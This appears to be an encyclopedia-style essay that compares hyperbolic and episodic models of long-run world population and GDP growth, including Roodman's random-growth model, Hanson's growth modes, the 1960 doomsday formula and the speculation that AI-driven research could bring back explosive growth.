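A high R² is easy to achieve for world GDP, because nearly all the variation lies in the last few figures. For Maddison's ten benchmark years from AD 1 to 1973, a curve that put world output at zero until 1820 and then matched every later figure exactly would have an R² of 0.996. Korotayev's quadratic hyperbola has an only slightly higher R² of 0.9986.

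Errors in neighbouring periods are also linked. After the Black Death, population stayed below its old path for generations, so the same shock causes errors at several later dates. The usual formulas are valid only if each error is independent of the last. Using them here counts one plague as several pieces of evidence and makes the fitted constants look more certain than they are. Linked errors can also be a sign that the curve is wrong, because a wrong curve will be too low for several dates in a row and then too high for several more.

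In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman points out that if any gap between a curve and the data can be attributed to error, then every curve fits, even the Manhattan skyline. A curve can be tested only if someone specifies how the errors should behave.

Researchers have fitted many curves to the same record. Golosovsky lists delayed logistic curves, hypergeometric functions and sums of exponential or logistic curves, all of which stay close to a hyperbola before 1960 without going to infinity. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, add regular oscillations and find a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. Allen Downey's blog post *The World Population Singularity* presents a curve that fits the population estimates up to 1950 well and becomes infinite in 2100. Downey knows of no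 theoretical reason to expect such a curve.

### Hanson's growth modes

The best-known alternative to a hyperbola is a sum of exponentials. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted such a sum to 54 estimates of world output from two million BC to AD 2000, most of them De Long's. Each term stands for a "growth mode", a way of life with its own constant growth rate. Hanson also tried a version that combined three modes more flexibly.

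| Mode | Doubling time, sum of four (years) | Largest term from | Doubling time, flexible version (years) | Largest term from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 | 2,000,000 BC | 224,000 | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 860 | 4700 BC | 909 | 4856 BC |
| No clear meaning | 58 | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 | 1903 | 6.3 | 2020 |

The sum of four exponentials misses the data by 1.8 percent on average, while the best hyperbola misses by 10 percent. But the sum has eight adjustable constants, a level and a growth rate for each term. A simple hyperbola has two, or three if the exponent is free, so some of the improvement comes simply from having more constants. Hanson found no good interpretation for the mode with the 58-year doubling time. It seems to be needed only because a sum of just the farming and industry modes would switch between them too abruptly.

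He therefore combined two modes x and y by the formula

output = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

If a is 1, this is the plain sum. A larger a makes the switch sharper, and an a close to zero makes it very gradual. The best fit has a = 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and a = 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. This version also has eight constants, and its average error is 1.7 percent. In this version, which Hanson prefers, the rise of farming was abrupt, while the rise of industry was so slow that the new mode overtakes the old one only in 2020. A model can therefore divide history into separate modes without implying a sudden takeoff around 1800.

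Hanson also refitted both versions to data up to 1900 and checked their predictions for the next hundred years. The sum of four predicted a 35-fold increase in world output, very close to the 37-fold increase in his data, while the flexible version predicted only a 22-fold increase. This is a much better test than a close fit to known figures, but the sum of four's success depends on the data series used. Roodman notes that De Long had added an extra quadrupling to his series between 1800 and 2000 to allow for better and more varied goods. In Maddison's figures, output grew less than 20-fold in the twentieth century.

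Taken literally, the model also implies that every mode existed from the beginning. If industry made up half of world output in 1903 and had always doubled every 15 years, its output around 1300 would have been worth less than a dollar a year. Roodman objects that such a model makes growth depend on the date instead of the state of the economy. Hanson suggests a less literal reading, in which a new mode becomes possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. This condition is close to Galor's threshold, but the fitted equation does not include it.

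### A step in the growth rate

Garfinkel contrasts two views of the Industrial Revolution. In the first, "stable dynamics", the same process has driven growth since farming began, and growth sped up as population rose. In the second, "phase transition", some barrier fell or some new feedback began, and the economy moved from slow to fast growth within a few centuries. He leans towards the second view, without much confidence.

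His most useful point is that a positive scale exponent in data that include the Industrial Revolution is not evidence against a step in the growth rate. Suppose population did not grow at all before 1700 and grew by a steady 2 percent a year afterwards. A scale exponent fitted to the whole period would be well above zero, because population was small when growth was zero and larger when growth was 2 percent. In Garfinkel's own regression, the exponent became significantly greater than zero only when he included figures up to about 1750.

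His other reasons come from economic history. China had roughly 30 times as many people as Britain and similarly advanced technology, yet the key inventions came overwhelmingly from Britain. For much of their history, South Korea's economy may have grown ten times as fast as North Korea's, which shows that institutions can hold back growth whatever the population. Garfinkel also thinks the sources of growth changed. He attributes much of China's growth between AD 200 and 1800 to new crops, reclaimed land and larger markets, and little to machinery.

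Roodman replies that economists use "technology" for anything that raises the output from given inputs, including institutions and culture. A larger population may try out more institutions as well as more ploughs. This reply makes Kremer's model compatible with most of Garfinkel's examples, but it defines "technology" so broadly that the model explains less about any one of them.

Garfinkel never puts his hypothesis into an equation. He does not specify how long the transition lasted or what growth looked like during it, so hardly any data could contradict it. Yakovenko offers a more definite version for population, in which growth has an exponential part and a hyperbolic part:

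dN/dt = gN + kN²

Here g is a constant growth rate and k is the same constant as in a simple hyperbola. While population is small, the first term dominates and growth is nearly exponential. Yakovenko needs two sets of constants:

| Period | g (percent a year) | Added by each billion people (percentage points a year) | Singularity date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC to about 1700 | 0.036 | 0.09 | 3130 |
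| About 1700 to 2000 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 2030 |

From 10,000 to 3000 BC, population roughly doubled every 1,900 years. It then gradually rose above this exponential path, and around 1700 it shifted to a new curve. Where the earlier and later curves cross, at 580 million people, the growth rate jumps from 0.09 to 0.39 percent a year. If the earlier curve had continued, the world would now have about 800 million people.

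Yakovenko's first curve fits the early population estimates reasonably well. It gives 190 million people in AD 1 and 342 million in 1000, compared with 232 and 323 million in HYDE 3.2. The sharpness of the jump around 1700 is less certain. In Maddison's tables, population grew by 0.24 percent a year in the sixteenth century, 0.08 percent in the seventeenth and 0.46 percent between 1700 and 1820. The curve's growth rate stays below 0.1 percent throughout the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Growth was therefore already well above the curve's rate before 1600, and slow growth in the seventeenth century makes the change around 1700 look more abrupt.

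### Roodman's random-growth model

Roodman wrote his study in 2020 and posted it as a preprint in May 2026. It is the most careful attempt so far to say how errors around a long growth curve should behave. He treats history as one outcome of a process that could have turned out differently. In simplified form,

growth rate = s·y^B + δ + random shocks

where y is world GDP. The first term is the part of growth that depends on size, with B as the scale exponent. The second, δ, is a constant rate of growth or decay. The shocks stand for plagues, wars, good harvests and lucky inventions, and they arrive continuously. A shock changes the level from which all later growth starts. An early invention can therefore bring forward everything that follows, and a plague can delay it.

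For any starting level of GDP, the model gives a probability for every level at a later date. Roodman chose the constants that made the actual sequence of figures most probable, taking each figure as the starting point for the next. This method can handle gaps as different as the 5,000 years between the first two figures and the nine years between the last two. To solve the equation exactly, he had to tie the size of the shocks to the other terms, and he acknowledges that this may misstate how random history was.

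He tested the method on simulated histories in which the true value of B was 0.55. His estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.14 for Kremer's method.

Roodman's preferred series starts in 10,000 BC with 4 million people producing $400 each, or $1.6 billion, and ends in 2019 with $73.6 trillion. The population figures come from McEvedy and Jones up to 1400 and mostly from Maddison afterwards, so they have the weaknesses of both sources. Roodman gives the oldest figures about a third of the weight of the newest. After 1950 he prefers one figure per decade, because yearly figures mix booms and recessions into the long trend.

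| Series | Scale exponent B | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| World GDP from 10,000 BC, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| World GDP from 10,000 BC, yearly figures after 1950 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| World GDP from one million BC, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| World GDP from one million BC, yearly figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| World population from 10,000 BC | 0.56 | 0.07 |
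| World GDP per person from 10,000 BC | 1.70 | 0.34 |
| GDP per person in France from 10,000 BC | 0.95 | 0.26 |

The four estimates for world GDP differ by more than their standard errors would explain, so the choice of data matters as much as random error. Errors in the early figures matter less. When Roodman cut the oldest figures by nearly two thirds, and later ones by progressively less, B fell to 0.49. When he raised them in the same way, B rose to 0.62.

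The model does badly before 10,000 BC. Fitted to yearly data and started one million years ago, it gives a 98 percent chance that the economy would never have taken off. This is one reason Roodman prefers the shorter series.

Roodman's preferred estimate of the exponent is nine standard errors below 1, the value needed for Nielsen's straight lines. That counts against a simple hyperbola for the whole period since 10,000 BC, though Nielsen's GDP curve covers only 1000 to 1955. Roodman also firmly rejects constant exponential growth, but Garfinkel's example shows that a step in the growth rate would lead to the same rejection. An exponent of about a half could even be an average of two regimes, such as Yakovenko's nearly exponential early growth and his hyperbola after 1700.

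The much higher exponent for GDP per person probably reflects how suddenly incomes began to rise. Roodman warns that his model suits this series less well, because income depends on both output and population. A single-variable model has no Malthusian mechanism to keep income flat while output grows.

### Checking each figure against earlier history

When a curve is fitted to the whole record, data from the Industrial Revolution help set its constants. To avoid this, Roodman refitted his model for each date from 1600 onwards, using only earlier figures, and simulated thousands of possible paths to that date. For 1820, for example, he used data up to 1700. He then checked where the actual figure fell among the simulated ones. If the model were right, the 14 results should be spread evenly from low to high, and one result should not help predict the next.

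World GDP in 1820, $741 billion in his series, was higher than about 95 percent of the simulated outcomes. In the discussion of Garfinkel's review he gives a p value of about 0.1 for 1820, which is consistent with that percentile if equally extreme low values also count. By itself this is weak evidence, since one result in ten would be at least as unusual by chance. But GDP in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the fit for 1870 included the 1820 figure and the fit for 1913 included those for 1820 and 1870.

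If the 14 results were independent, a run of three above the 90th percentile would occur somewhere among them only about 1% of the time. That figure overstates the evidence, because the pattern was picked out after the results were known. But a separate check on the fit to the full series gives a similar result, since neighbouring errors are correlated (p = 0.007). Roodman concludes that growth in the nineteenth century "broke with the past".

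Output rose faster between 1700 and 1913 than the model predicts, even though growth in the model already speeds up as the economy gets larger and the model allows for a good deal of random variation. The steepening of this particular curve therefore doesn't fully account for the Industrial Revolution, which is evidence against Nielsen's claim that output showed no unusual acceleration.

The test does not show that the economy stagnated beforehand, since growth in Roodman's model accelerates, with interruptions, for thousands of years. It also cannot date the break closely, because his figures for 1700, 1820, 1870 and 1913 are between 43 and 120 years apart. The result depends on a rough estimate for 1700. If output that year was 10 percent higher than estimated, growth over the next 120 years would fall from 0.52 to 0.44 percent a year, which would make 1820 less unusual. Because the test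 uses total output, it does not show how much of the extra growth went into higher incomes.

After 1960, growth was instead lower than the model implied, and the last four results, for 1990 to 2019, were all low. An economy that moved from one steady growth rate to a higher one would show this pattern, growing faster than a hyperbola implies during the change and more slowly afterwards. A hyperbola interrupted by a long boom and then a slowdown would show it too. Roodman himself thinks that richer models, such as Galor and Weil's unified growth theory, can better explain both the Industrial Revolution and the steadier growth that followed.

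### Which exponent, and which description is simpler

Some of the disagreement between Garfinkel and Roodman was about what counts as hyperbolic growth. Garfinkel's review mostly tested whether B equals 1. Roodman objected that any B above zero leads to a singularity, so rejecting 1 leaves open whether B is above zero. Garfinkel agreed. He had concentrated on 1 partly because the archaeological graphs were too rough to distinguish small positive values of B from zero.

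The difference matters for Nielsen's argument because he infers from a straight reciprocal plot that nothing changed. If B is about a half, the plot bends even when growth follows a single law.

Christiano argued that continuous but irregular acceleration is simpler than a series of exponentials and should start with a higher probability. The number of adjustable constants gives a rough measure of simplicity:

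| Description | Adjustable constants | How it accounts for the Industrial Revolution |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman's random-growth model | 4, one of them for the size of shocks | Rising growth plus luck |
| Nielsen's three population hyperbolas since 10,000 BC | 6 | Part of the third curve |
| Yakovenko's two curves, up to 2000 | 6 | A change of constants around 1700 |
| Hanson's growth modes | 8 | A new mode outgrows the old one |
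| Garfinkel's phase transition | Not specified | A lasting step up in the growth rate |

Nielsen's description is simple mainly over the period that a single line fits. His single line for GDP needs only two constants, but his account of population since 10,000 BC needs six and leaves out the 1,200 years of transition between its lines.

Extra constants make it easier to fit the data, so each particular set of them should be considered less probable before looking at the data. Christiano also suspected that people take three exponentials seriously only because they grew up with stories about an agricultural and an industrial revolution. He argued that those stories rest on much the same guesswork as the population figures that Garfinkel distrusts. Three exponentials also fit the figures after 1500 very badly, and these are the best figures available.

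Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries need not look like a sum of exponentials. He also pointed to the spread of potatoes and maize from the Americas to the Old World at the start of the period, a one-off event that allowed the Old World's population to grow. This is a reasonable defence of the hypothesis, but it means that the period after 1500 can't be used to test it, and the figures from before 1500 are too poor to use instead.

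They also disagreed about whether a long list of differences between farming and industrial economies is evidence of a sudden change. Garfinkel listed seven, from energy and transport to schooling, finance and organised research. Christiano replied that a long list makes a sudden change less likely, because seven causes that vary separately will produce a gradual change in the total. Garfinkel answered that one cause can set off another. He cited the economic historian Robert Allen, who argued that trade made English wages unusually high, that high wages and cheap coal made labour-saving machines profitable, and that the machines then encouraged further research. Such a chain explains why several things could change together, but it also requires a trade boom before the machines, so growth would have begun to rise before the supposed break.

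Roodman added a theoretical reason to expect acceleration. In standard growth models, output grows at a steady rate because the modeller assumes that some input, such as technology or population, grows steadily. If every input instead depends on past output, the economy almost always either shrinks or accelerates. Roodman saw no comparably simple theory of growth in episodes. Garfinkel pointed out that economists do have models in which an industrial sector overtakes farming, and Galor's disappearing equilibrium is another example. These models are more complicated than Roodman's equation, but they include the change in income per person that his leaves out.

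One of Roodman's simulations blurs the contrast between smooth laws and sudden breaks, because it produced both a long stagnation and a takeoff from equations that never changed. He ran a model economy with four inputs (technology, capital, population and education) twice, starting technology, capital and education at 0.03107 in the first run and 0.03117 in the second. The first economy declined permanently. The second stayed nearly flat for a very long time and then exploded around 1800, a date he had arranged by his choice of starting values.

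Roodman's model is simpler than Hanson's, which is some reason to prefer it, but Roodman's own tests show that its four constants are too few. In the discussion, he accepted that growth may be "best seen as episodic".

### Regional jumps and the world total

The world curve can be smooth even if growth changes abruptly in every region. For example, five regions of equal size could each start out growing by 0.1 percent a year, and then, one after another, 50 years apart, their growth rates could jump to 1.1 percent.

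| Years after the first jump | Regions that have jumped | World growth just after the jump (percent a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4 | 1.01 |
| 200 | 5 | 1.10 |

World growth also rises a little between jumps, as the fast regions make up more of the total. Each region speeds up by one percentage point at once, but no single jump raises world growth by more than 0.2 points. With one estimate per century, the world total would appear to accelerate steadily. Growth stops rising once every region has jumped, so the example does not produce a lasting hyperbola. For the acceleration to continue, later jumps would have to be larger or come faster.

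Christiano described a similar process, in which a small group grows faster than the rest of the world but affects the world total only once the group makes up a large part of it. Anton Howes, an economic historian who joined the discussion, applied the idea to inventions. The first farms to replace the plough with a tractor gain the most, later ones gain less, and the gains end when every farm has one. Many such bursts look like continuous growth if they come close together and like stagnation if they are far apart. The size of the affected sector matters too. A great advance in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have raised world GDP, because most people worked in farming.

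Regional totals can also mislead in the other direction. Christiano thought China was accelerating too and might have industrialised within a few centuries of Europe, because its population seemed to have more than doubled in the eighteenth century. Garfinkel attributed most of this growth to wider markets and to American crops grown on land unsuitable for rice or wheat. He cited estimates that Chinese industry shrank by half between 1600 and 1840 and that income per person fell by about a quarter. In a world total, China's population growth looks like part of the same acceleration as Britain's industrial growth.

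Christiano was not troubled by the differences between the two countries, because he thinks random variation of 500 years either way is normal. Roodman's simulations vary even more. Of 20 simulated histories that began with the actual output of 10,000 BC, one took off by 3000 BC, and others had still not taken off by AD 5000. A law that allows this much variation is compatible with an abrupt takeoff in Britain around 1800, so even strong evidence for the law would not support Nielsen's conclusion that no takeoff happened.

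## The slowdown since the 1960s and the forecasts drawn from the curves

Hyperbolic growth requires the growth rate to keep rising, but the growth rate of world population has fallen since the 1960s. Roodman puts the peak at 2.1 percent a year in 1968, and other estimates put it a few years earlier. By July 2026 the population was 8.30 billion and growth had slowed to 0.83 percent a year, according to Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which uses United Nations data. The world now adds about 69 million people a year, compared with about 74 million in 1968, when its population was less than half as large.

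On a simple hyperbola, the number of years left before the singularity is 1 divided by the growth rate. The growth rate in 1968 implied a singularity in 2016, while the rate in 2026 implies one in 2147. If population had stayed on one hyperbola, both rates would give the same date.

The table compares actual population with the 1960 formula of von Foerster and his co-authors and with the curve that Kapitza fitted in 1996.

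| Year | Actual population (billions) | 1960 formula (billions) | Growth rate the formula requires (percent a year) | Kapitza's curve (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| 1974 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| 1987 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 1999 | 6.0 | 6.6 | 3.6 | 6.1 |
| 2011 | 7.0 | 11.6 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| 2020 | 7.9 | 26.6 | 14.4 | 8.3 |

The hyperbolic formula gives about 27 billion people for 2020, more than three times the actual number. Since 1960 population has grown almost in a straight line, by a billion every 11 to 14 years, so its percentage growth rate has fallen.

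In its 2024 projection, the United Nations expects world population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and decline to 10.2 billion by 2100. The UN puts the chance of a peak before 2100 at about 80 percent, according to AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak*.

The economists Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick expect the peak much sooner, at 9 billion in 2056, according to 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平* (2026), a Chinese news report on their paper. The paper, *Terra Incognita* (2026), estimates that world fertility is probably already below replacement, the number of children per woman that keeps a population stable in the long run. Population can keep growing for decades after fertility falls below this level, because the large generations born earlier are still having children. Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global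 economy* calls this demographic momentum.

### How people marked 13 November 2026

*Science* revisited the doomsday paper in October 2026 with a news report and a commentary by the economist Javier Birchenall, both excerpted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026). Birchenall calls the formula's failure a warning about "extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances".

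In 1962 the public health expert Harold Dorn predicted that the forecast would prove unreliable in record time (Gibbs 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*). He was wrong about the totals. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula began to lose accuracy only around 1993. The formula's curve crossed the actual population that year at about 5.6 billion, but the formula required growth of 3 percent, about twice the actual rate.

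Demographers also objected that a population can't double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. That limit rules out the singularity, but the formula's doubling time does not fall below nine months until 2025, when it gives a population of about 120 billion. The limit therefore doesn't explain why growth left the curve half a century earlier.

The singularity date had an error margin of five and a half years, which extends to 2032. Even with the date moved to 2032 and the other constants unchanged, the formula gives too high a population for mid-2026, about 31 billion.

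Several writers used the occasion to argue about what von Foerster had meant. Luis Rocha, who knew him and discussed the paper with him, thinks Birchenall missed the joke. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026), he says von Foerster wanted to show that past data cannot predict a system that adapts, and that people should act on population growth before the planet's limits forced them to. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, also reads von Foerster's paper as an argument for deliberate self-regulation, which fits its proposal to hold population steady by cutting the birth rate. Even if the date was a joke, the paper's predictive claims were serious enough to test.

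### Kapitza's symmetrical slowdown

Kapitza expected population growth to slow. In his model the yearly increase peaks at 105 million people in 2007 and then falls in a mirror image of its rise. For mid-2026 his constants give 8.9 billion people, 7 percent more than the actual figure, and a yearly increase of 87 million, about a quarter too high. This is respectable for a forecast made 30 years earlier, and far better than the 1960 formula's.

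A linear forecast would have been even more accurate. World population grew from 5 billion in 1987 to 6 billion in 1999, and adding another billion every 12 years gives 8.25 billion for 2026, within 1 percent of the actual figure. Total population changes slowly, so a forecast can be close even if it assumes the wrong mechanism.

The yearly increase in population is a better test of the symmetry, and Kapitza's model fails it. If the slowdown mirrored the rise around 2007, the increase in 2026 would equal the one in 1988, which was close to the 1989 peak of about 88 million. The actual increase in 2026 is about 69 million. The peak also came 18 years earlier than in Kapitza's model and was lower.

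His curve also levels off without ever declining. In 2084, about when the UN expects population to start falling, his constants give 11.7 billion people and an increase of 24 million a year. A lower ceiling, such as the 10 to 12 billion he suggested in 2006, would bring the total closer to the UN's, but the equation still could not produce the decline that would eventually follow if fertility stayed below replacement.

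### A law or a description of a period

One explanation of the slowdown is that growth followed the hyperbola while more output led to more surviving children, and stopped following it when people began choosing how many children to have. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children.

Von Foerster heard this argument within weeks of publication. In von Foerster's papers, MacEachern found a November 1960 letter from a woman in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, who had two teenage daughters and was pregnant again in middle age. She wrote that if women could have only the children they wanted, "our problem of over population would soon be regulated". Von Foerster replied that he agreed wholeheartedly. In his formula, however, people's cooperation could only speed up growth unless they built a control mechanism.

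The slowdown is strong evidence against hyperbolic growth as a permanent law, but much weaker evidence against Kremer's loop as an explanation of earlier centuries. In that loop, more people produce more ideas, ideas raise output, and output supports more people. Falling birth rates break only the last link. Kremer's fuller model even includes this break, because richer families in it eventually have fewer children.

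Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick find that most of the fall in fertility has come from poor and middle-income countries, and from women with less money and schooling. This raises problems for the proposed causes of the slowdown. Kremer's model relies on rising income, and the model of Korotayev, Malkov and Khaltourina on rising literacy. Neither predicts this pattern, though income and schooling may still explain much of the earlier decline in rich countries.

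In a passage that Roodman quotes, the physicists Johansen and Sornette call singularities "mathematical idealisations" that do not occur in reality but foreshadow a change of regime. They compare this change with a phase transition, such as water turning to steam. On this view, the curve's rise to infinity means that the process behind it will give way to another, not that population will become infinite.

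Population growth changed its behaviour before the singularity, as Johansen and Sornette would expect. But this is weak support for their idea, because population cannot become infinite, so any hyperbolic trend in it must end before its singularity. To be informative, the idea has to specify when the change will come or what the new regime will look like. Johansen and Sornette put the singularity around 2052, but the growth rate peaked more than 80 years before that. The fitted curve did not indicate whether the new regime would bring smaller families, famine or faster growth.

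### Nielsen's break around 1950

Nielsen's world fits end in 1950 for population and in 1955 for output, because he accepts that growth left its old path about then. He denies any comparable break around 1750 or during the Industrial Revolution. His reciprocal plot for world GDP allows a comparison of the two judgments:

| Year | Actual GDP compared with Nielsen's curve | Gap on the plot (percent of its height in AD 1000) | Does Nielsen count it as part of a break? |
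|---|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 14% below | 4.5 | No |
| 1913 | 38% above | 1.7 | No |
| 1973 | No comparison, because the curve became infinite in 1972 | 0.8 | Yes |
| 2001 | No comparison, for the same reason | 3.3 | Yes |

On the plot, the break that Nielsen accepts was still smaller in 1973 than the 1913 gap that he dismisses. He could answer that output returned to the curve by 1950, whereas the later gap kept growing. Persistence is a reasonable criterion, but a slowdown was certain to meet it, because output had to fall below this curve before 1972 and stay there.

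He also defines a takeoff more strictly than a slowdown. He does not count a change from one growth pattern to another as a takeoff, but the slowdown he accepts, which began around 1955, was also such a change. World GDP grew by 4.9 percent a year between 1950 and 1973, up from 1.8 percent between 1913 and 1950, so that slowdown began during the fastest growth on record.

World population rose above Nielsen's hyperbola for the years 1000 to 1950 instead of dropping below it around 1950. It was 22 percent above the curve by 1973, and the curve caught up only in about 2022. If any departure from the fitted curve counts as a break, population first broke upward, and so did Africa's output around 1820. If a break has to begin or end in stagnation, neither 1955 nor 1820 qualifies. Nielsen can conclude that there was a slowdown but no takeoff only by using a different rule for each.

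### The cancelled singularity

World output matters more than population for forecasts, because economic growth could in principle keep accelerating without more people. Alexander (2019) argues in the blog post *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* that technological progress used to speed up because growth produced more people and therefore more researchers. When population growth slowed, that source of acceleration disappeared. He suggests that artificial intelligence (AI) could bring it back, because money could buy AI systems that do research.

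The timing fits only loosely. A child born in 1968 turned 25 in 1993, so the slowdown in births could not have reduced the supply of new researchers until about then. But world output growth had already fallen, from 4.9 percent a year in 1950–73 to 3.0 percent in 1973–2001. Some other cause, such as the end of the postwar recovery, must explain the first part of the decline.

A simple model shows what AI would have to change. Suppose that output Y is technology A multiplied by a fixed number of workers, and that technology grows at a rate proportional to the number of researchers:

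growth rate of A = g × researchers

If the researchers are a fixed share of a constant population, this rate is constant and growth is exponential. Now suppose that machines do the research and that society spends a fixed share of output on them. The number of researchers becomes mY, where m is the number that each unit of output buys. Output grows at the same rate as technology, so

growth rate of Y = g·m·Y

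This is simple hyperbolic growth without any growth in population.

The result depends on how much harder new ideas become to find. If the effort needed for each percentage improvement rises in proportion to A^φ, the scale exponent in this example falls from 1 to 1 − φ. At φ = 0.45 the exponent would be 0.55, Roodman's estimate for world GDP since 10,000 BC. At φ = 1 growth would be exponential again, and above 1 it would slow down. Roodman acknowledges evidence of falling returns to research, but points out that output can still accelerate if investment in research rises fast enough.

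Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, examined a wider range of growth models in a 2021 report. *A note on historical economic growth*, from Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, summarises his finding that in most of the models, full automation of both research and the production of goods leads to explosive growth. Growth would begin to accelerate before automation was complete if automation went faster than it has in the past. Cold Takes adds that automating research alone would probably be enough for explosive growth. These results depend on machines being able to replace people in all the relevant work, which the history of population and GDP cannot establish.

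### Roodman's date of 2047

Roodman's forecast is based only on past data, with no assumption about AI. When he runs his random-growth model forward from world GDP in 2019, the median year in which output reaches infinity is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years on either side. In the model, the probability that output never reaches infinity is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. The straight line on his logarithmic graph reaches 500 trillion dollars in 2037, nearly seven times the output of 2019.

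That tiny probability assumes that the model's equation is right, since the range accounts only for random events and uncertainty about the model's constants. In his own test, Roodman found that growth since 1990 had been slower than the model predicted. This shortfall matters for the 2047 forecast, because a curve with his exponent and a singularity in that year would have grown by about 6.5 percent a year in 2019. World GDP doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average growth rate of 3.7 percent a year.

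When Roodman starts the model in 10,000 BC, the median year of explosion is 1527, which is centuries too early. This doesn't refute the model, because actual output stayed close to the middle of the simulated range for most of history, but it shows that the explosion in any single history can fall far from the median date.

Roodman does not believe that output will become infinite, as his equations predict. He argues that this prediction arises partly because innovations in the equations spread around the world instantly and in infinitely small steps. As an alternative, he describes an economy that grows in discrete steps, starting with one unit each of labour, capital, education and technology and producing one unit of output. If each generation adds an amount equal to current output to every input, output goes from 1 to 4 to 36 to 1,764. The growth rate rises in every generation, but output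 is always finite.

Including natural resources in the model could change the result more drastically. In one simulation, Roodman added a stock of resources that sunlight renews and economic activity depletes. The extra input made the explosion come a thousand years earlier, but the explosion then used up the resources and output collapsed. He regards the simulation as a sign of possible instability, not as a forecast.

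Roodman also takes the conventional forecast seriously. Population growth is slowing and poorer countries will eventually finish catching up, so world growth could settle at 2.5 percent a year or less. Income per person in the United States has kept growing steadily even though population growth there fell from 2.9 percent in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s. He finds no simple theory that explains this steadiness, and cannot tell whether the recent slowdown is permanent or a pause lasting about a century. His date is best read as what one equation implies if the pause ends, not as a probability to plan around.

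### Why a smooth past would not settle the future

Growth along a smooth hyperbola becomes very fast near the singularity, so a past without jumps does not imply that future acceleration would be gradual. With Roodman's exponent of 0.55, each doubling of output takes about 32 percent of the time left before the singularity. Output doubles in a little over six years when 20 years remain, and in less than eight months when two years remain. People living through those last years would see a sudden change, even though the equation had stayed the same for thousands of years.

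The world economy is also no longer on that curve. Returning to it in 2026 and reaching the singularity in 2047 would require growth of about 8.7 percent a year, more than double the 2000–2019 average. If growth instead accelerated smoothly from 3.7 percent, the singularity would be about 49 years away. The historical curve does not show which of these would happen, or whether growth would start accelerating again.

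In the old loop, more output could produce more inventors only after children had grown up, which takes a couple of decades. A new loop might not have this delay, because machines that do research could multiply as fast as factories could build them and power stations could supply them with electricity. Their growth might still be gradual, because experiments, construction and the spread of new methods take time, but the time it takes to raise children would no longer limit it.

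Growth could also accelerate dramatically if past growth came in separate jumps, as Cold Takes points out in discussing Hanson's growth modes. Hanson extended the pattern of earlier modes and found that the world economy could enter a new one within a century, with a doubling time of two weeks or less. Even if output doubled only every two years, 40 years would bring 20 doublings, a millionfold increase. But the projection relies on very few earlier transitions, and Cold Takes sees no strong reason for the next one to follow their pattern.
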